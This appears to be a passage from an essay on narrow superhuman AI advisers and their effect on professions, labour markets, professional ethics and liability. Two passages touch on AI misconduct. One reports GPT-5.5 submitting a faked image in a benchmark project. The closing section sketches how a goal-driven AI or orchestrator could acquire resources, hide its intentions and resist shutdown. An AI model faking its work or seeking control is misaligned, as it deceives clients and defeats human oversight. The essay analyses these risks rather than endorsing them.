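Chess programs have been superhuman for longer than almost any other kind of AI system. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and for about two decades no human has had a realistic chance against the best programs. Professional chess has not collapsed, although the first two steps of the procedure suggest that it should have, since finding good moves is a chess player's central task.

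Chess has done well even though machines play it better than people. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 200 million members in 2025. Spectators want to watch people play, so machines are no substitute, and the rules forbid players from consulting a machine during a game. The international correspondence chess federation, by contrast, lets players use engines, and nearly all top-level correspondence games end in draws.

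Chess engines have still changed the work of professional players, who now spend much of their time memorising openings that a program has checked. A teenager with a laptop can get better analysis than any coach could once provide. Prize money supports only a few players, and many others make a living by teaching.

Anyone using the procedure should therefore ask whether customers want the result or want a person to produce it. Most professional work is less protected than chess in this respect. The shop owner wants her tax return to be right and doesn't care whether a person prepares it.

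### Translators

Most people who pay for a translation want the text, so translators are a better guide to what could happen to other professions. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) reports a study that compared local labour markets in the United States after the launch of the Google Translate app. Translator employment fell in areas where more people adopted the app. Demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs also fell.

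The national figures are consistent with this. According to AI Directory's summary of a *Financial Times* report, growth in the number of translators slowed around 2010. Over the past five years, their share of US employment has dropped almost 20 percent from its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the average for the whole economy. One translator of legal and academic texts said rates per word had fallen by about half.

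British translators reported similar losses in a survey by the Society of Authors, a trade union. The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) reports that 36 percent had lost work to generative AI and 43 percent had lost income. Translators who had lost work or income may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high for the whole profession.

Autor and Thompson's theory fits the fall in translators' pay but not the fall in their employment. If machines had removed the expert part of translation, newcomers should have entered it. But a person who checks a machine translation still has to know both languages and compare the two texts line by line, so the occupation is almost as hard to enter as before. People translate far more than they used to, but mostly without a translator, so software has met much of the extra demand that the formula would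 have counted as work for translators.

### Radiologists

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. AI models have beaten radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises an article in the magazine *Works in Progress*. But American radiologists are in short supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, including 1,470 that were more than 60 days old.

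Radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Even if a machine did all of that work at no cost, employment would fall by just 20 percent if the elasticity of demand were 0.5. Radiologists would still need medical training to advise other doctors and, for some, to operate on patients, so the occupation would not open to people without that training.

AI has also not taken over reading images. Only 48 percent of radiologists use AI, and models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis and that radiologists will work alongside AI.

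Demand has also grown. Radiology caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging faster and cheaper. But Americans were also getting older and more of them had health insurance, so this increase doesn't measure how strongly demand responds to price.

High pay partly reflects limits on the supply of workers. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the number of practising radiologists rose about 12 percent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 Americans. Training takes five or six years and places are limited, so extra demand has raised pay and workloads more than employment. In an occupation that was easier to enter, the same demand would have created more jobs and smaller raises.

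Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, concludes from radiology that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI becomes something like general AI. If he is right, a world of narrow systems would be good for workers. But translators lost work and income to systems that at first could do little except translate. Radiology is also an incomplete test, because no system that stays superhuman in every hospital has yet been allowed to read scans alone.

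### The labour market in 2026

Figures for the whole economy are harder to interpret than those for one occupation. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off.

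The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. More specific evidence comes from industries that use AI widely. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of their job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share in the whole economy barely changed. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but the industries that adopted it fastest may also have hired the most during the boom.

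The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures what AI can do rather than what employers have done with it. It uses 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

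| Date | Best score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

Anthropic reports the November score, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the earlier rise came from how developers set up the agents. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the July tests added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The leading model could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for its rivals. The scores are therefore a poor measure of progress in the models alone, but an employer could use the same set-up.

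Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required physical work or talking to people, and every project came with a complete brief, so a score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of remote jobs. Finding out what a client wants is a large part of many professions, as it is for the lawyer with her partnership agreements. Checking the results also takes skill. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

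Other tests of real work have been less favourable to AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

### If only narrow systems existed

These figures reflect general-purpose models, which affect many occupations at once. A model that gets better at reading documents becomes more useful in law, insurance and accounting at the same time. If only narrow systems existed, an occupation would be safe until someone built a system for it, and workers would have two advantages they lack in December 2026.

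People would still have to link the domains. The shop owner's accountant might lose the work of preparing her accounts but remain useful for noticing that an earlier dialysis date will lower the price of her half of the shop. This work could pay well because it requires some knowledge of several fields, but it would last only until developers built a good orchestrator. It also might not employ many people, since a client with five excellent advisers may need one hour of an accountant's time instead of ten.

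Displaced workers could also move to domains that no system yet covered, which would help them but put pressure on the people already there. Suppose a new system eliminates 37 percent of the jobs in a domain that employs a million people. If all 370,000 displaced workers move to an uncovered field that employs 740,000, its workforce grows by half, and pay will probably fall. Developers would build specialist systems for the most profitable domains first, so the fields that remained uncovered would tend to be small or poorly paid.

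Many people could not easily change occupations in any case. The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could switch with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A bookkeeper who spent three years qualifying for a safer profession might find that a specialist system could already do that work.

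### Whether professionals lose their skills

People who keep their jobs may get worse at tasks that a machine helps them with. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A specialist AI system analyses the video and marks possible polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They counted only examinations the doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Doctors may therefore have missed an adenoma in about one more patient in every 17.

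*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, and the two periods may have differed in season or in the kinds of patients. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors' skills declined.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The figures are the percentages of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

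| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but it did not teach them much. Their average detection rate stayed above its starting level in the last phase, when the system was off, mostly because of who did the examinations. Three doctors whose rates had been below the group's average from the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in that phase, so their results counted for less in the average. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and patients, almost none of the gain remained.

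The Norwegian trial does not fully rule out the loss of skill reported in the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error ran from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The Polish study's margin ran from an 11 percent fall to a 47 percent fall. A moderate loss of skill, with the odds falling by 11 to 24 percent, would fit both, although the two studies counted slightly different things.

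How much such a loss matters depends on what doctors still have to do alone. If a superhuman system examined every patient and never failed, doctors' own detection rate would matter as little as an accountant's ability to do long division. It would matter a great deal if the system broke down or if doctors had to catch its mistakes.

### Training juniors

Beginners have traditionally learned a profession by doing its simpler tasks, which are often the first to be automated. NPower (2026), a charity that trains people for technology jobs, gives the examples of answering helpdesk requests, entering data, testing software and writing basic code. Employers now want candidates for early-career jobs to have two or three years of experience, which those jobs used to provide.

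The reason is partly financial. Suppose a junior earns $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $50,000, so training her costs her employer $10,000. If a machine can do the routine work for almost nothing, training her costs nearly $60,000. She may also leave for a competitor as soon as she is useful, so each firm would prefer to hire people another firm has trained. A similar problem appears in Autor and Thompson's example of accounting clerks, where automation raised experienced workers' pay but also made the job harder to enter.

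Workers without degrees may lose the most. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 15 million Americans without a four-year degree in jobs highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of them work in jobs that have historically led to better-paid ones.

AI systems can also help with training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI assistance later scored better on quality measures than doctors who trained conventionally. But the study compared only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could have produced the difference.

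Stopping training too early can cause a lasting shortage, because replacements take years to qualify. American diagnostic radiology programmes offered 1,241 training places in 2026, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*. At around that rate, a five-year halt after Hinton's advice would have added about 6,000 to the country's shortage of radiologists. A profession that expects a superhuman system within ten years still has to decide how many beginners to train in case the system arrives late or never becomes reliable enough to work alone.

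### Status

Status does not always follow income. Accounting clerks' wages rose, but few people would say the job became prestigious. Radiologists are among the best-paid doctors, yet one who used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists are badly burnt out.

Translators have more reason to feel they have lost standing. Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, describe a fear that translators will become mere correctors of machine output and no longer feel the text is theirs. They add that translators' responses vary, partly with how well they know AI and how confident they are in their creativity and cultural knowledge. Translators of novels may be more likely than translators of instruction manuals to still feel like authors.

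Chess players kept their standing because the public ranks them against other people. Doctors and lawyers could find it harder to keep theirs, since their authority rests largely on knowing more than anyone else their client can consult. A patient who has had a better diagnosis from a machine may still value a doctor who listens and explains what the treatment will be like. But many other people can do that well, including nurses, who earn much less.

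## What becomes of professional ethics when the machine is the better expert

Patients can't check a diagnosis for themselves, so the medical profession requires doctors to be competent, put patients' interests before their own, keep their information confidential, and explain the options before asking for consent. Doctors who break these rules can lose their licence. Lawyers owe their clients much the same duties.

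These rules assume that the person with the knowledge is also the person a court or regulator can punish. That assumption fails with a superhuman specialist system, because the system knows more than anyone involved, but only people and companies can pay damages or lose a licence.

### What remains of each duty

Professional bodies have so far mostly applied their old rules to the new tools. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told lawyers to understand what a generative AI tool can do and to check its output as closely as the tool and task require. According to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules*, AI creates no new ethical duties, and lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) describes a draft opinion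 on when a lawyer must report an opponent who fails to check what an AI tool wrote.

Such rules work when the lawyer is more expert than the tool. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. But the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also requires lawyers to keep control of strategy and never delegate professional judgement. If a system's strategy were better than any lawyer's, a lawyer who changed it would usually make it worse. Opinion 512 partly anticipates this by acknowledging that lawyers may eventually need AI tools to do certain tasks competently. Competence would then mean giving the system the right facts, knowing where it fails, and noticing when an update has changed it. California's bar already tells lawyers to reassess their systems periodically because updates can change them.

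Loyalty is harder to preserve. One lawyer can't normally represent both the shop owner and her brother in a dispute over the shop. But if one legal AI is better than all the others, both will want to use it. Two copies that share no memory could keep each sibling's secrets better than two partners in a law firm. The same company would still own both copies, though, and it might earn more from a long dispute than from a quick settlement.

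Whoever controls the servers takes on a duty of confidentiality. The State Bar of California warns that an AI agent with access to a firm's email and files could disclose one client's information in another client's case. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from it, and a standard contract clause is not enough.

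Informed consent might survive even if nobody can explain how a superhuman system reached its recommendation. Patients already take lithium for bipolar disorder, although scientists don't fully understand how it works. To consent, they need to know how often it helps, what harm it can do and what the alternatives are. Tests can provide much of this information for a machine's advice. The patient also has to decide which risks are worth taking. Powell (2019), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, argues that many medical decisions depend on value judgements of this kind, and that medicine therefore needs wisdom more than intelligence.

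The threat of losing a licence works on people because they want to keep their income and reputation. A machine has no income or reputation to protect, but its developer does, and a regulator could withdraw a faulty version everywhere on the same day. That is a more powerful sanction than suspending one bad doctor, but it may be too powerful to use, because millions of patients would lose their adviser at once.

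### A doctor who disagrees with a better diagnostician

Suppose, using invented figures, that a diagnostic system correctly diagnoses 95 percent of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs, and an experienced doctor correctly diagnoses 80 percent. Half of these patients have a clot, each is as accurate for patients with a clot as for those without, and the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor and the system would disagree on 230, with the system right in 190 cases and the doctor in 40.

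| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Always overrides the system | 800 |
| Always defers to it | 950 |
| Overrides it only when she knows something it doesn't | 970 |

The last row assumes that she has extra information in 40 of the disagreements and is right in 30 of those 40. She might have noticed a swollen leg that nobody recorded, or suspect that a laboratory mixed up two samples. Her confidence alone doesn't count, since she presumably felt sure in many of the 190 cases she got wrong. If there is time, she should give the system this information and ask again.

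A doctor who defers to the system on the diagnosis must also still decide whether to treat. Suppose that she suspects a clot, the system does not, and she has no extra information. The chance of a clot is still 17 percent. If missing a clot is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she should treat whenever the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. She should therefore treat this patient, even though the system is probably right. If only one such patient in ten had a clot, the chance would fall to about 2 percent and she should not treat.

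In practice, it is hard to show that a system is right more often. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes a comparison that used unedited emergency records and hundreds of clinicians, and recommends clinical trials as the next step. Science Media Centre Spain (June 2026) published expert comments on two other studies in which AI did well. One system, AMIE, exchanged text messages with actors who followed scripts. The other, MIRA, worked from real historical records, but its advantage over doctors came mostly from conditions with clear test results. A doctor whose patient has vague symptoms would have weaker grounds for deferring to either system.

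The main argument for deferring to the machine is the figure of 950 in the table. A doctor who overrides a better diagnostician out of pride harms patients. But US law gives doctors little protection if they defer and the advice is wrong. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) explains the problem. Courts judge doctors by the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would normally do. A doctor who follows unusual advice from a machine and harms the patient may be liable, while one who ignores it and gives the usual treatment is generally safe, even if the machine was right. Doctors are therefore safest legally if they use the system only to confirm ordinary decisions, which wastes most of the benefit of a superhuman system.

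Jurors may be more forgiving. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient came to harm. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave no similar protection.

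A doctor might override the system because she has examined the patient and it may not have. However, an override leaves a record that the system warned her. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI system had found it. Doctors who expect this may start to defer to the system even when they have good reason not to.

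Disclosing the disagreement respects the patient's right to decide. The doctor could tell her, "According to the system, you don't have a clot, and when we disagree it is right about five times out of six. I'm worried because your leg is swollen." This makes it harder for her to claim later that nobody informed her, but it doesn't protect the doctor from a claim that the diagnosis itself was negligent. It can also leave a frightened patient to work out whether the doctor or the system is right, so the doctor should add a recommendation. Disclosure is most valuable when the disagreement would change the treatment and there is time to talk.

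Medical bodies want people to remain responsible whichever option the doctor chooses. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) allows AI to perform well-defined tasks independently, but "always under human accountability". The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* reports stricter policies from June 2026, under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously.

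It can be unfair to hold professionals accountable for a system they hardly control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A hospital that expects its doctors to follow the system in nearly every case has made the decision for them, so the hospital should bear the liability. The developer should pay when the system is defective.

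The law is moving slowly towards this, mostly in Europe. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. In the United States, many states considered bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that none had passed by mid-year.

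### When one client's advisers follow different codes

Suppose the shop owner tells a therapist in California that she will kill her brother if he blocks the sale. The therapist must take reasonable steps to protect him. That duty goes back to the 1976 Tarasoff case, in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. If the shop owner tells her lawyer instead, the American Bar Association's model rules allow but do not require the lawyer to reveal the threat to prevent a reasonably certain death.

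Human professionals can follow different confidentiality rules because the client chooses whom to tell. With an orchestrator, she types into one box and software decides which adviser receives the message. If every adviser followed the therapist's rule, clients would hide facts needed for their defense from the legal AI, but if all followed the lawyer's, potential victims would lose protection. The rule should depend on the role the client thought she was speaking to, and the orchestrator should tell her which role that is before she starts. It should also ask her before passing anything on, since sharing a legal secret with an outsider can destroy its protection in court.

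A duty to warn also works differently for a system with millions of clients. Suppose 10 million people use a counselling system and 100 of them plan to kill someone. The system detects 95 of them but wrongly suspects 1 percent of everyone else. It would report 95 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. The police could not investigate them all, and people who heard about the false alarms would stop confiding in the system. The system would need a much higher threshold for a warning than a therapist with forty patients uses, or people would have to review the cases first.

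### Laws against AI therapists

States have used their licensing power to keep AI from providing therapy. Illinois's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide it. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. A therapist who uses AI to record or transcribe sessions needs the client's specific written consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

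By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). Vermont's law prohibits AI systems from delivering mental health services independently (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026), while Tennessee's prohibits systems that present themselves as qualified professionals. California considered a ban on advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, 2026), but the governor vetoed the bill (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). Utah permits therapeutic chatbots under conditions such as telling users that they are not talking to a human (Ohio House of Representatives, *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*).

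These laws protect people from untested products, which a vulnerable person cannot reliably tell from tested ones. But *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* objects that the bans also cover systems that developers have adapted to therapy and shown to follow accepted clinical practice. Some early evidence suggests such systems can help. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults by Heinz and colleagues, depressive symptoms fell more among people who used a chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. The researchers did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff monitored the conversations for safety.

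The bans would do much more harm in a world of superhuman specialists. In Nevada, school staff may not give a student's words to an AI system and ask whether the student is in crisis, according to Quartz (2026). If a system were better than any counsellor at detecting suicide risk, some students would die because of this rule. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting systems that pass an independent trial and keeping the ban for all others.

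### Who would write a code for machines, and who would enforce it

Developers, professional bodies and governments are the obvious candidates, and each has a conflict of interest or a gap in its knowledge. Developers already publish rules for how their models should behave and can build those rules into training. They also profit from the advice. Professional bodies know what goes wrong in practice, but they represent people who compete with the machines. The Illinois branch of the social workers' association called the state's therapy law a win for "professional integrity" as well as for the public, according to the state's licensing department (IDFPR, 2025). Governments can investigate and fine, but few officials could judge a superhuman adviser.

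Professional bodies could sensibly draft the duties for each domain, with independent laboratories testing whether AI systems meet them and a public regulator enforcing them. The American Medical Association has begun to move this way. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, it plans to set standards for clinical AI tools with specialist societies, regulators and developers. Clients should also help set the duties, because doctors and lawyers have no more authority than their clients on questions such as how long an adviser may keep a client's secret.

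Regulators have started to approve AI advisers in narrow roles. In 2025, the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The licence belongs to the firm, and named solicitors answer for what the system does. In Utah, a system from Doctronic can renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The American Medical Association's chief executive responded that both patients and doctors had to be able to trust such technology (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

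### Whether a test could replace a licence

An exam is a better test of a person than of a machine. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also hold a conversation and notice that a patient is frightened, so examiners don't have to check. A system with a perfect score might do neither reliably. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that exam-style benchmarks can't measure clinical ability. The benchmarks also draw on doctors' knowledge and leave out what nurses and other staff know.

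Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* make a similar complaint about tests for medical superintelligence. Before hospitals deploy such systems, they want standard tests based on clinical tasks as complex as real cases, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026). Another paper in the same journal, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), offers a partial answer. It divides medical work into five categories that clinicians have validated, including treatment decisions, writing notes and communicating with patients. A regulator could use such a list to license a system for some tasks and not others, which would suit narrow AI better than a single licence to practise medicine.

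Even a realistic test has to be very large to rule out rare disasters. In Utah's pilot, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If a system makes no serious error in *n* independent cases, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below roughly

3 / *n*.

A system that made no serious errors in 250 cases could still harm up to 1.2 percent of patients, or 12 in every 1,000. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the doctors would have to check 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error. A machine can process that many much faster than a human trainee, but somebody has to pay for the checking, and an update could invalidate the result. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who spoke to Spichak, pointed out that nobody has a framework for continued evaluation of medical AI.

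Testing could therefore replace the part of licensing that decides who may start practising. It would not compensate an injured client or investigate a complaint. A licence for a machine adviser would also need compulsory insurance, a public record of errors, and a named person with the authority to switch the system off.

### Whether the professions should survive

Richard Susskind, a lawyer who studies technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, think the professions may not deserve to last. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), they describe a "grand bargain" in which society lets doctors, lawyers and others control their own fields in return for competent and honest service. The bargain made sense when expertise was in people's heads and in books that only specialists could use. But it has served many people badly, because most of them can't afford a good lawyer or see a leading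 doctor. The Susskinds regard the professions as one way of sharing expertise and expect technology to provide better ones. If it does, there would be little reason to protect lawyers for their own sake.

Their argument is strong for services valued only for their result. If the shop owner gets a correct tax return for a few dollars, it is hard to see what she has lost. The argument also requires anyone who defends a professional monopoly to explain what they would tell people who can't afford its services.

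The best reply is that professionals also refuse requests. The sociologist Eliot Freidson argued in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) that professions are an alternative to the market and bureaucracy, because their members can put the purpose of their work above what a customer or a boss demands. An auditor, for example, can refuse to sign false accounts. In 2006, two anaesthetists refused to take part in the execution of Michael Morales in California, and the state had to postpone it.

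Professions don't always pass this test. An independent investigation concluded in 2015 that officials of the American Psychological Association had colluded with the US Defense Department to keep the association's ethical guidelines loose enough not to constrain harsh interrogations. A machine, with no career to protect, could refuse such work more consistently than people do.

But the AI system's owner could also remove its refusal to do wrong from every copy in an afternoon. A government that wants thousands of doctors to do something wrong has to persuade or threaten many of them, and some will talk to journalists. With a single medical AI system, it has to pressure only one company. The case for keeping human professionals is therefore strongest where a client, an employer or a state may want something wrong done, as in prisons, audits and decisions to confine a patient against their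 will. The case is weak for routine work, which is most of what professionals sell.

### Ethics as a domain

The shop owner's fifth adviser tells her whether it would be wrong to sell her half to a stranger. People already rate moral advice from AI highly. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked 900 Americans to rate the advice. On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In an earlier part of the research, a group of 501 people also preferred an older model's explanations of moral judgements to those of ordinary Americans.

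The study measured the perceived quality of the advice. The participants were not facing the dilemmas themselves, and nobody followed up with the letter writers to see whether the advice helped. Appiah also writes for newspaper readers, who may want an elegant or surprising answer, while developers train language models partly on what people rate highly. A model's advice could therefore win this comparison because it is clearer and kinder, even if it is no wiser.

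Popular approval is an especially poor test of moral advice. In 1958, a Gallup poll found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. An adviser that told such couples to separate would probably have received high ratings.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be a moral expert. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who understands moral arguments, gathers the facts and has time to think should reach better conclusions than someone who does not. A superhuman system would have all three advantages. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as other people's, so training in ethics may not remove even simple biases.

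Sarah McGrath has raised the deeper problem that no event confirms a moral judgement the way an eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction. To find out whether an adviser is reliable about right and wrong, a client has to compare its answers with her own, and when they disagree, she can't tell whether the adviser is a better judge or is mistaken.

David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that a person should defer to an adviser who really is more reliable. He imagines that he tends to support his government's wars at first and regret it later, while a friend is usually right from the start. When the next war comes, he thinks he should trust the friend, because other people will suffer if he insists on his own judgement. His example also suggests an answer to McGrath, since a person can check an adviser's track record against her own later views. But this works only if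 the adviser did not cause her to change her mind. Someone who talks to a persuasive system every day may come to agree with it whether or not it was right.

Alison Hills answers arguments like Enoch's by saying that a good person needs moral understanding as well as true beliefs. Someone who visits a sick friend only because an app recommended it has done the right thing without understanding why it is right. They will also struggle when the friend wants to be alone. This is a good reason to think for oneself when there is time and the stakes are low. It is a much weaker reason when a mistake would seriously hurt somebody else, because the victim gains nothing from the moral development of the person who made it.

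Mass deference would also risk leaving moral errors unnoticed. If one AI system gave millions of people the same bad moral advice, those who might otherwise have noticed the error would be getting their moral views from that system.

An adviser can avoid much of this dispute by giving the shop owner reasons she can judge for herself. It might point out that her brother turned down another job because she had promised to keep the business in the family, and suggest offering him the first chance to buy her half. If she sees why the promise matters, she doesn't have to take the advice on trust.

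## How this world differs from one with general AI

A single general AI could replace all five of the shop owner's advisers. It would have her blood tests, her accounts and the partnership agreement, and could work out for itself how a change in one affected the others. This would probably be better for her, but it is less clear that society would gain, because a system that can connect medicine, money and law for a client could also use that ability for other purposes.

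The table compares three hypothetical worlds. It includes one with several general AIs because some apparent advantages of narrow systems come only from their number. The world of December 2026 looks most like the last column, except that it has competing general-purpose models instead of general AIs.

| | Many narrow systems | One general AI | Several general AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets goals and joins the domains? | People or an orchestrator | People set the main goal, the AI does the rest | The same |
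| How could a catastrophe happen? | Misuse of one ability, or harmful interactions | The AI or its owner seizes control, or someone misuses it | The same, plus conflict or collusion among the AIs |
| Who holds power? | Many owners, or whoever owns the decisive domain or the orchestrator | The owner, or the AI itself | A few owners, or the AIs |
| How fast do science and AI research move? | Fast within domains, slower between them | Fast almost everywhere | Fast almost everywhere |
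| How easily can people trace and reverse mistakes? | Easily within a domain, with difficulty between domains | With difficulty, and withdrawing the AI affects everything | With difficulty, but rivals can check it and replace it |

### Goals and the links between domains

In a world of narrow AI systems without an orchestrator, a person decides at every handoff what to pass on and what to do next. This is tiring, but it gives her many chances to stop. In a world with general AI, the shop owner could tell one system to sort out her retirement, and it would choose the intermediate goals. It might approach a buyer before she had decided to sell. She could reserve some decisions for herself, but she would have to think of them in advance.

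An orchestrator removes much of this difference. Even without one, a person with the final say may not have real control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that people can act on their own values with a badly distorted picture of reality. If the health adviser exaggerated how fast the shop owner's kidneys were failing, she might sell for reasons that were her own but based on a mistake.

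The study also predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. Suppose such teams win because they work faster, and their human members accept most of what the AI suggests. Narrow advisers alone could then cause important work to drift away from what people value, even though a person approved all of it.

### Why a narrow system is unlikely to seize control

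An AI system with an ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to acquire money and computing power and to stop people from switching it off, because these help with almost any goal. To succeed, it would have to understand its own situation, predict how people would react, hide its intentions and carry out a months-long plan across many fields. AlphaFold could become far better at predicting protein structures without gaining any of these abilities.

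The length of a task matters as well as its breadth. *Comments on CAIS* summarises the services model as one in which each service works only on its current task and does not try to maximise anything over the whole future. For example, a translation system whose task ends once it has translated a page gains nothing from owning more computers next year.

A specialist could still be dangerous if its domain involved long-term planning. A superhuman military strategist, for example, would have to predict and deceive its opponents. An orchestrator might be worse. Ngo warns that one with its own goals could use the specialists to achieve them, so it could combine hacking, persuasion and biology even though no specialist could do all three.

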